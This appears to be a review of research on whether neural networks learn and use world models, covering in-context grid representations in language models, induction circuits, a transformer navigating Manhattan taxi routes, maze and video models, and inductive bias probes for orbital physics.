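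More recent studies show a similar gap but don't test the effect of a hint. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, compared people with two older networks at identifying celebrities. The networks had learned the faces well enough to score 96.7% on blurred photographs, about the same as people (97.1%), but on two-tone versions they scored only 37.5%, while people scored 76.2%. Basoc, Cosma and Radoi (2026), in *Spatial Colour Mixing Illusions as a Perception Stress Test for Vision-Language Models*, found that vision-language models can give confident but nonsensical answers about colour-distorted images that people recognise easily.

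A causal model of how images arise can help with recognising an object completely covered by a draped cloth, when its shape has to be inferred from the folds. *3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) found that features from convolutional networks didn't explain how accurately people recognised such objects, even after further training for each condition of the experiment. A hybrid system came closer to human performance by generating images of possible shapes and using the network's features to measure how well each one matched the input. This supports the usefulness of causal structure for interpreting hidden objects, but the researchers supplied the generative model, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn such structure from images.

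## Putting structure learned from a prompt to new use

Someone who has just seen the original photograph can immediately use it to interpret a Mooney image. To test language models for a similar ability, researchers put an unfamiliar structure in the prompt and check whether the model can use it for a task other than the one that revealed it. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns about the structure has to be in its activations.

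### A grid hidden in a list of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then listed the words along a random walk that moved one square horizontally or vertically at each step. Llama-3.1-8B saw only this list and had to continue it with a word that was a grid neighbour of the last word in the list.

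The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over its recent occurrences, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the model had read enough words, the plot resembled the grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By about layer 26, they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

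Two measures replace judging such plots by eye. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. Because it falls whenever all the vectors shrink, researchers often divide it by the same sum over all pairs:

normalised energy = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs)

Distance correlation is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the distance separating their vectors and the number of steps between them on the grid. A good match has low energy and high distance correlation.

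Suppose the grid has only four words, with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "sand" and "milk" below them. There are four neighbouring pairs, and two diagonal pairs that are two steps apart. If the vectors form a square with sides of length 1 in the same arrangement, each neighbouring pair contributes 1 and each diagonal pair contributes 2, so the normalised energy is 4/8. Other arrangements score worse:

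| Arrangement of the vectors | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Square matching the grid | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1 |
| All equally far apart | 4/6 = 0.67 | Undefined |
| Square with "bird" and "milk" swapped | 6/8 = 0.75 | −0.5 |

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions started to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also compared the model with a rule that copies a word's neighbours perfectly once the word has appeared in the prompt. With 50 words drawn at random, this rule would succeed 64% of the time after 50 draws and 98% after 200. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out perfect copying, but a real network might need to see a pair of words several times before it copies them reliably.

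The model can use the new structure even when that structure doesn't dominate its activations. When the researchers arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the model learned to follow that order, even though the two main directions in its activations still showed the ordinary week and the scrambled ring appeared only in the next two.

### Copying and averaging

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. When a word comes up again, induction heads use this information to find the word that followed it earlier and predict that word again. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in the walk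 are always neighbours on the grid, so this prediction is always valid, and the model can make it without representing the grid.

Arditi switched off heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total probability the model gave to valid next words:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid words |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
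| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Switching off 32 induction heads made the predictions much worse but left the grid visible in the activations. The geometry is therefore not enough for good predictions. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the grid, which suggests that the grid comes from mixing each word with the one before.

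To test this, Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this was enough to make the grid appear in a PCA plot. The four-word example shows why. The words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, so every pair is √2 apart. "Apple" then becomes apple + (bird + sand)/2, and the others change in the same way. Neighbouring words are now 1 apart, and diagonal pairs are still √2 apart. These are the distances between the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so a single averaging step lowers the normalised energy from 0.67 to 0.50 and gives a distance correlation of 1, which are perfect scores on both measures.

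The toy model doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of words to appear, since previous-token heads are active from the start. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller account in which averaging happens repeatedly, across both the prompt and the layers. They prove that each word's vector approaches a fixed value as the prompt gets longer, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k at position k. From layer to layer, these values come to reflect the graph. The proof assumes that attention follows a pattern similar to that of induction heads. Yang and colleagues found that this pattern accounted for more than 70% of attention connections in real models. The proof shows how averaging could produce the geometry, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that geometry.

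### Evidence for more than copying

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, PCA showed both graphs in separate, perpendicular sets of directions. They say that copying would have produced a single blend. However, PCA directions are always perpendicular, and averaging over both sets of neighbours might produce a similar picture. Applying Arditi's toy model to the mixed walks would test whether it does.

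They also copied the final position's activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. The model even favoured links that the ring prompt had never contained. But it had read the grid prompt before producing those activations, so it could have copied the links from that prompt.

Steering is somewhat better evidence, because it used one direction for many prompts. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the model 45% of the way towards the grid's predictions, while a random direction and one computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Steering worked much less well on the links missing from the ring prompt. The study also found that the normalised energy in a ring prompt rose from 0.785 to 0.828, although it should have fallen as the model learned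 the structure. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers structure, which is possible, but a copying circuit could account for much of what they found.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also concludes that a model doesn't rely only on copying. It tests five-word walks on a 6-by-6 grid, only some of which had appeared earlier in the prompt. But this doesn't exclude copying, because an induction circuit needs to have seen only pairs of words, not the whole sequence. The grid allows 120 different steps, counting both directions, so a walk of 1,000 words would include each step about eight times on average. A test that excludes copying needs a correct answer that never followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

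### Predicting after a short delay

Lepori and colleagues designed such a task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, but first ran a simpler test of whether models could use the structure slightly later. They used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, with words arranged on grids or lines of 16 or 25 places. All four are chat models, whose text is formatted as a user's message followed by the model's reply. In the "prefilled" condition, the walk was part of the reply, and the model had to continue it. In the "instruction" condition, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the prediction.

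The models reliably chose a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. The energy and distance correlation were about equally good in both conditions and, if anything, slightly better with the instruction, so poorer representations were not the cause. Longer walks didn't help. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert because a probe or similar measure can find them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

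Copying could explain the difference between the conditions. In a prefilled reply, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can use it to find earlier occurrences. When formatting tokens follow the walk, the model has to retrieve that word before it can look up its neighbours. If copying is the explanation, the geometry may not have produced the good predictions in the prefilled condition either.

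### Moving to another place on the grid

In the "adaptive world modelling" task, the model reads a walk on a grid and then a few pairs of words that illustrate a rule, such as moving two places down. It then has to apply the rule to a new word. The examples are necessary because rotating or reflecting the grid leaves the walk looking the same, so "down" has no meaning until the examples fix a direction.

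If the rule is to move one place, a model can do fairly well without learning it, by choosing any word that appeared next to the query in the walk. On a 16-place line, 15 words have a next word. The word at the start has only one neighbour, and the other 14 have two each, so guessing succeeds (1 + 14 × ½)/15 = 53.3% of the time. On a 4-by-4 grid, 12 words have another word below them. Two of these have two neighbours, six have three and four have four, so guessing succeeds

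(2 × ½ + 6 × ⅓ + 4 × ¼)/12 = 33.3% of the time.

The open models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both the one-step and two-step rules, and generally struggled on the other combinations. For the one-step rule, this is barely better than guessing a neighbour. Guessing a neighbour can't explain the two-step result, because the right answer never comes directly after the query in the walk, but a model could still score 33% by elimination. Only eight words have another word two places below them, and the prompt gave six of these pairs as examples, using 12 of the 16 words. If a model rules out those words and the query itself, it has three left to choose from.

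The models could often learn the rule when they didn't have to infer the grid. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples, where the model needed that structure to learn the rule, than in the walk.

They take this as further evidence that the model fails to use what it has encoded. Arditi's account predicts the same result for a different reason. In the walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, but in a two-step example it isn't, so averaging no longer pulls neighbouring words together. The researchers didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show whether the model had a usable map it failed to apply, or only traces of which words had appeared together.

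### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the task. These models can write out their reasoning before answering. With walks of 1,500 words, some did well on the one-step and two-step rules for lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. All four models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

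Both Gemini models got nearly every answer right when the prompt gave the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually identified a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid. The grading was lenient, because a model could name the right kind of grid without being able to place any word on it. Telling the reasoning models the grid's size and explaining that the examples mapped one position to another improved their scores, but not to 100%.

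A model could also use the structure by working out the layout in written reasoning, without relying on the geometry of its activations. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it less accurate, but Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning.

### Learning from other people's grids

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) later found that worked demonstrations help. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, they put up to 32 solved tasks before the question. Each contained its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and an answer, with the words in different places. A model therefore couldn't copy the layout from a demonstration, but it could learn what kind of task it faced. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations helped even when their graph had a different shape from the one in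 the question.

Lepori and colleagues had tried three solved tasks without changing the words' positions, and their models still did poorly. The two studies used different models and numbers of demonstrations, and Matsutani and colleagues made the task easier by counting only the model's preference among words on the graph. It is therefore hard to say which difference mattered.

Better encoding doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Linear probes could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the normalised energy of the walk barely changed. But the information was encoded in a different place, since probes fitted to prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The activations also shifted almost perpendicularly to the directions that encoded the graph.

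To test whether the models used this information, the researchers repeatedly erased it from the words in the walk at every layer and erased random directions as a control. Erasing the graph information lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations. The models also paid relatively more attention to the walk, and the words in the examples matched the graph more closely than before.

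This is causal evidence that the same kind of information can be nearly unused in one prompt and matter in another. It doesn't prove that the models use a complete map. The erased directions may also record which words came next to each other, and a model could get some answers by chaining two stored steps. Matsutani and colleagues say that elimination and other shortcuts account for part of the gain, and that the models only partly use the representation.

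Demonstrations also improved results on Othello, web tasks and the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers did not test whether the models used an internal representation on these tasks, and demonstrations can also teach a model the format of the answer. The puzzle score gave credit for each correct cell, so copying the input would have scored 51% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second.

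Training may also teach a network to use structure from its context. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers trained to find rewards in many environments. As the transformers gained experience in a new maze, their representations came to roughly mirror its layout, although the training objective didn't require this. The study concludes that the networks' learned strategy depends on that structure.

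### Learning the rules of unseen games

A network can also adapt by changing its weights as it receives new input. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. They trained their network, WARC, on recordings of other games and then gave it recordings of a new one. At each turn, it predicted the next screen, received the real one and adjusted its weights, replaying some earlier turns to avoid forgetting them.

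Most of the screen stays the same from turn to turn, so copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of cells right. The researchers therefore used the games' source code to identify 69 "mechanics", such as a tile that rotates any piece placed on it, and scored only the cells that each one changed. They counted a mechanic as learned once accuracy reached 80% and stayed there.

| Method | Accuracy on changed cells | Mechanics learned |
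|---|---|---|
| Trained on other games, no updates | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| Trained on other games, with a recurrent memory but no updates | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| Looking up similar earlier turns | 32.9% | 23.2% |
| Updates only, starting from random weights | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| WARC, trained on other games and updated | 69.1% | 81.2% |

WARC learned half of the mechanics within about 80 occurrences. Before seeing a mechanic in the new game, it predicted only 3.7% of the changed cells correctly, so it carried over few usable rules from other games. Its earlier training mainly helped it learn new rules quickly. A method that looked up earlier turns did much worse, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain most of WARC's success. When the researchers kept a mechanic's own occurrences out of the updates, accuracy on that mechanic stayed near the level without updates, so the improvement did not come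 just from adapting to the game's appearance.

Onoda and colleagues then put WARC's predictions to a new use, choosing actions. A fixed search program favoured actions whose predicted results were new, and its official efficiency score rose from 0.15 to 0.46. The researchers had written the program to use WARC's predictions, so WARC didn't have to determine how to apply the rules it had learned. A language model that has inferred a grid from a list of words has to determine how to use the grid without such a program.

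## Testing navigation on unfamiliar routes

Two research groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about the transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. One inferred from the routes the model produced that its map was incoherent, while Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in its activations. Both sets of measurements seem sound, so the groups disagree mainly about how much one can infer about the model's map from its wrong turns.

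In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from taxi records that gave pickup and drop-off points but not routes, and filled in routes on a street graph with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and an end token, but not the intersections along the way. The researchers trained one network on shortest paths, another on "noisy" shortest paths, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

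All three networks did well on ordinary tests. Almost every turn they ranked first was legal, and at least 96% of their routes between new pairs of origin and destination were valid. The first network also usually found the shortest path.

### Two routes to the same corner

A model's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is rarely full. Distinguishing this program from one that tracks the board requires looking many moves ahead.

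Their two metrics therefore compare whole continuations. If two routes have reached the same place and have the same final destination, exactly the same continuations should be legal after both. This criterion resembles the definition of a causal state, but it considers only whether a continuation is legal, not how probable it is.

Suppose a town has two rows of four corners, A to D above and E to H below, with two-way streets between neighbouring corners. From A, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to F. A network that allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second has treated F as two different places. The *compression* metric counts such errors.

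The *distinction* metric covers pairs of different places. B and C allow the same next moves (west, east and south), so a test of single turns can't separate them. But the continuations "east, east", "east, south, east" and "south, east, east" are legal from B and not from C. If the network treats two of these three as legal only from B, its recall is 2/3. If it also wrongly treats one other continuation as legal only from B, two of the three differences it draws are real, so its precision is also 2/3.

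A network gives every token some probability, so the researchers counted a turn as allowed if its probability was above 1%. To test compression, they sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked the probability of each token when the same continuations followed the other route. The pair failed if any token fell below the threshold.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
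|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network separated different places almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only single turns, so the failures appeared only when they looked more than one turn ahead.

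A score of 0.50 may reflect a low error rate per move. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 moves, so if each had an independent 0.05% chance of falling below the threshold, the network would pass only about 47% of the time. The score also depends on the choice of threshold, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes an alternative test partly to avoid such a sensitive parameter.

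However, transformers can pass the test. An Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on comparisons between different sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements.

### Detours and impossible streets

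To see whether these errors matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With random detours on 1% of turns, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours on 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network's share barely fell until detours reached 75% of turns, when it was still 74%. When the researchers instead chose the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the share was 51%.

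The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program started with the true intersections and added real streets wherever a route followed them. When a network made an illegal turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that made the largest number of the following moves legal. The random-walk network's map contained streets that left an intersection in one direction but led somewhere in a different direction, and many that would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

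As a control, the researchers took correct routes and introduced random errors at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so isolated errors in writing down directions can't explain the tangled map. But the control doesn't rule out that the network has a good map and loses track of its position. It would then make turns that are legal somewhere else, perhaps several in a row, and the program would draw them as streets that don't exist.

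*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites the taxi study as a reminder that good predictions don't prove that a model has learned the right structure. It is no safer to conclude from a model's bad routes that its map is wrong.

### The map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues tested that inference on the random-walk network. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then decoded the taxi's position on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections.

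A linear probe in the original study had also found the current intersection 99% of the time, so the finding that the network encodes its position was not entirely new. To test the more important question of whether the network uses this information, the researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination and edited the activations at layer 11. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's real intersection and added the direction for another one, also one move from the destination but on a different side. If the network uses the encoded position, it should then make the move that would be right from the second intersection. It did so in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% when the researchers used random intersections and none without an edit.

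The researchers also tested whether the network encodes how the streets connect. For each compass direction, they trained a linear probe to predict which intersection a move would lead to, and tested it on intersections left out of its training. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves, and almost never right when the researchers shuffled the answers. This is good evidence that the network encodes these connections. The evidence that it uses the map is narrower, because the position edit tests only one move at a time.

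To find the destination, the network relies on a separate representation of the direction from the taxi to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they erased it, the share of long rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. A network can therefore follow the streets but often miss the destination, which is one reason to score the two abilities separately.

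### How a weak signal leads to an illegal turn

The network stores 4,516 intersection directions in a small part of its residual stream, with 90% of their variation in 244 dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, so activating one also partly activates others. This arrangement, which researchers call *superposition*, saves space but makes it possible for the network to mix up intersections.

Let s be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and c the cosine similarity between its direction and that of a wrong one. The wrong intersection then has a strength of

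cs + n

where n is the contribution of noise. The wrong intersection looks stronger than the true one if n is greater than (1 − c)s. With c = 0.65 and a strong signal of 500, this takes noise of 175. If the signal drops to 200, noise of 70 is enough.

Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn will probably still be legal, and it can use its recent positions to recover. When the signal is weaker, the network can confuse the true intersection with less similar ones, which share fewer of its legal moves.

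The unfamiliar routes weakened the signal. The rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. The network did worst in states where the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% on the test rides, but they produced 57% of the illegal turns. Even so, the network reached its destination on 81% of the test rides and made an illegal turn on only 8.5%.

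Superposition explains only some of the illegal turns. In 29% of them, the signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. In another 16%, a signal for ending the ride was already active far from the destination. Removing the noise or strengthening the signal made illegal turns less likely in all the main kinds of failure, while random edits of the same size had little effect.

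The researchers then strengthened the correct position after every move:

| Test | Original network | With the position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours on 75% of turns | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The 63.1% is higher than the 51% Vafa and colleagues reported for the same kind of detour, but their figure had a standard error of 5 points, so sampling error may explain much of the gap.

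The results show that the network can navigate better when it has a clear signal for its position. They don't show that it could have produced that signal itself, because the researchers tracked the taxi on the true map and supplied its correct position. Even with the repair, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed, some probably for other reasons. In a larger set of detour rides without the repair, 10.7% ended with the network stopping in the wrong place, which can happen without an illegal turn.

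### What the compression score measures

A network should fail the compression test when it represents one place as two. Beckmann and colleagues found that the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they checked, including the 94 that failed. The failures arose later, during the continuations.

To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. With destinations up to four moves away, the compression score was 0.983. With destinations more than 60 moves away, it was 0.167, and illegal turns were far more common. The score therefore depends heavily on how hard the rest of the ride is. A poor network can also score fairly well if it makes the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, a smaller network had a compression score of 0.404, although only 1.8% of its test rides avoided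 an illegal turn.

None of this makes the original measurements wrong. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model in terms of the sequences a network allows, and the random-walk network falls short by that definition. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on its directions. But their results don't support the further claim that the network's internal map is incoherent, because that claim requires evidence from inside the network.

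### Networks that learned from shortest paths

The reanalysis didn't find a precise map in every taxi network. The same decoding method was at least 90% accurate for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one. Their activations also contained much less information about where each street leads. Both networks had a working goal compass, so they may have learned to head in roughly the right direction without a precise map.

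The low percentages partly reflect the decoding method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe found the position 92.3% of the time, while the method based on averages found it 53.9% of the time. The averages worked better for editing, however, changing the next move as intended in 35.5% of scenes, compared with 20.5% for the probe. So the network encodes a good deal about its position, but the researchers found no direction that reliably controlled its behaviour.

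Random walks visit more varied situations, which may be why they produced a better map. However, the random-walk data also contained about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data, so the amount of training could explain the difference. That explanation is less likely for the noisy network, which processed more tokens in total by repeating its data five times.

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, compared two networks more closely on small grids with new place names each time. They trained one to continue random walks and the other to find shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every place once, using a million examples for each. They then erased the activations for all past direction words at the input to one layer at a time. On loops of at least four moves, the random-walk network failed when they erased these in the early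 layers but was always right when they did so at layer 8 or later, because by then it had moved the information it needed elsewhere. The shortest-path network recovered only gradually across layers and relied on the direction words throughout.

On larger grids, the random-walk network predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly, while the shortest-path network found only 3.6% of the routes from one edge to the opposite one. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a whole route is harder to get right than a single step. The erasure result is better evidence that the networks use different methods, although it doesn't establish that the information at layer 8 forms a map.

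The training objective also affects how well a network handles detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the Manhattan random walks to predict both the next token and their own next final-layer activations. They prove that a network that does both perfectly must keep a belief state, meaning that its current activations contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. With random detours on 75% of turns, 95% of routes from the network trained on both predictions were valid, compared with 85% for one trained only on the next token.

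Beckmann and colleagues found that both smaller networks, which had also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, lost track of their position less often than the original network. Their maps were not clearly better, so a network can navigate better by using much the same map more reliably.

### Missing, misread or not recruited

Three explanations are worth checking before drawing conclusions about a network's world model from a failure like the taxi network's. The network may lack the relevant structure. It may have the structure but represent its current situation incorrectly, as the taxi network did when it lost track of its position. Or it may have the structure but not use it. These explanations can overlap, since a network with a weak position signal both represents its situation poorly and fails to use the right part of its map.

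| Explanation | What to do | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Try several kinds of probe and edit on familiar inputs | None does better than its controls |
| Misread | Decode the state at the moment of failure, then write in the correct one | The decoded state is wrong or weak, and the edit repairs the output |
| Not recruited | Add a cue that doesn't contain the answer | The right behaviour appears with the same weights |

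Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connected cells, followed by the correct path. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that represented particular connections. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a network misread the maze and take a path through the wall there.

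One of their networks solved 96.6% of ordinary mazes but failed when a maze's list of connections was longer than any in training. It used a separate learned vector for each position in the text, so it had never learned to handle the extra positions in a longer list. When the researchers instead added a connection by switching on its feature, without lengthening the text, the network responded correctly in 35% of cases. Its later layers could therefore sometimes use an extra connection that the network couldn't read from a longer list. The low success rate means there may be other problems too, but a test based only on longer lists would have missed this ability.

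### A pendulum that doesn't swing

Video models can be tested similarly by having them continue a motion unlike those in their training. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video models to generate videos of an object hanging from a shaking ceiling. They trained the models on 5,206 simulated videos in which the object always started at rest, and the training objective included no physics terms.

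A real pendulum swings more slowly when it swings wider. If θ is the largest angle in radians, its period is approximately

T(θ) = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings. Between 10° and 60°, the full formula gives an increase of 7.1%. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a model could ignore it and still predict them well.

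The researchers released the object from various angles up to 60° without shaking the ceiling. Given a single frame at 60°, one model, Hunyuan, left the object motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of a true swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing, and the swing's period increased with the angle, as it should. Five of the six models passed this test with two seconds of history. Only Wan passed from a single frame, in three of four attempts with different random seeds.

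Hunyuan seems to have failed to use what it had learned, but the extra frames also supplied part of the answer. For the pendulums in the training data, one full swing takes about 1.8 to 2.5 seconds, so a two-second history shows most of a swing or more. A model could copy that rhythm without having learned why wider swings take longer. Wan's success from a single frame is stronger evidence that it learned the law, because one frame doesn't show the period.

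As a causal check, the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through a video. Wan's object changed its motion accurately in 60 of 63 cases, even though the earlier frames were the same. This rules out simple replay of training videos. But the researchers changed the input, not the activations, so the check doesn't identify what inside the model produced the motion.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, did examine the activations of video models, including a smaller version of Wan. Linear probes on the best model distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with about 81% accuracy on average. Probes on the compressed video that the models receive as input scored 50%, which is chance. Earlier studies had found that such models fail to extrapolate basic mechanics in the videos they generate, so here too the activations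 may contain information that doesn't show up in the output.

The causal evidence is weaker than in the taxi study. The researchers added noise to one layer at a time and used their probes to measure how implausible the resulting video was. In Wan, noise in the early layers did the most damage, while the probes worked best much later, around layer 22 of 30. Early noise can disrupt everything that follows, whether or not those layers represent physics, and the probes used to measure the damage may be flawed. A closer equivalent of the taxi experiment would edit the encoded speed of a ball and check whether the generated ball landed where it should at the new speed.

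## Testing what a network extrapolates from a few new examples

The tests described so far mostly examine a network after its training is over. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead train the network a little further on a few labelled examples of a new task, then look at its predictions for other inputs. The team includes several of the researchers behind the taxi study.

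A few examples never determine the rest. If 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, then 3 could go with 6 or with 8. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some continuations over others. A network that has learned how Othello works should favor rules that depend on the board position. Once it learns that one sequence of moves has the label 1, it should predict the same label for any other sequence that leads to the same position.

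### Scoring the guesses

The inductive bias probe examines a network's predictions after retraining, whereas the probes in earlier sections read its activations. For a world with a limited number of states, the researchers toss a coin for each state and label every input in that state with the result. They retrain a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for others. They do this 100 times, each time with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the original network.

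Two scores summarise the predictions:

respecting states = the share of datasets on which two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction

distinguishing states = the share of datasets on which two inputs in different states receive different predictions

Both are averages over many pairs of inputs. Suppose there are four datasets, inputs a and b share a state, and c is in another:

| Input | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
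|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions for a and b agree on three of the four datasets, so this pair scores 0.75 for respecting states. The predictions for a and c differ on two of the four, so that pair scores 0.5 for distinguishing states.

An ideal learner would always treat a and b alike, so it would score 1 on the first measure. It would average 0.5 on the second, because two independent coin tosses match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. If 0 means chance agreement on the first measure and identical predictions on the second, the example's scores become 0.5 and 1.

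Neither score means much alone, because a network can get a perfect score for respecting states by giving every input the same prediction, or a perfect score for distinguishing them by guessing at random.

### Good orbits, bad forces

The main experiment tests whether a network can go from describing the shapes of planetary orbits, as Kepler did, to explaining them with a force that also applies to other problems, as Newton did. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. It predicted new orbits very well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

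An orbit's state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They retrained the network on simple functions of the state and compared its predictions with those of a learner that received the state directly. The predictions matched poorly, and the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

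They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its predicted forces were badly wrong, although the true ones always point at the sun. For the size of the force, they used a larger set of simulated systems and a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. The right formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

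where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. For a simple learner that received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because that learner was told the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no learner could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the retraining data. With the masses fixed, those points are enough to calculate the force elsewhere on the orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

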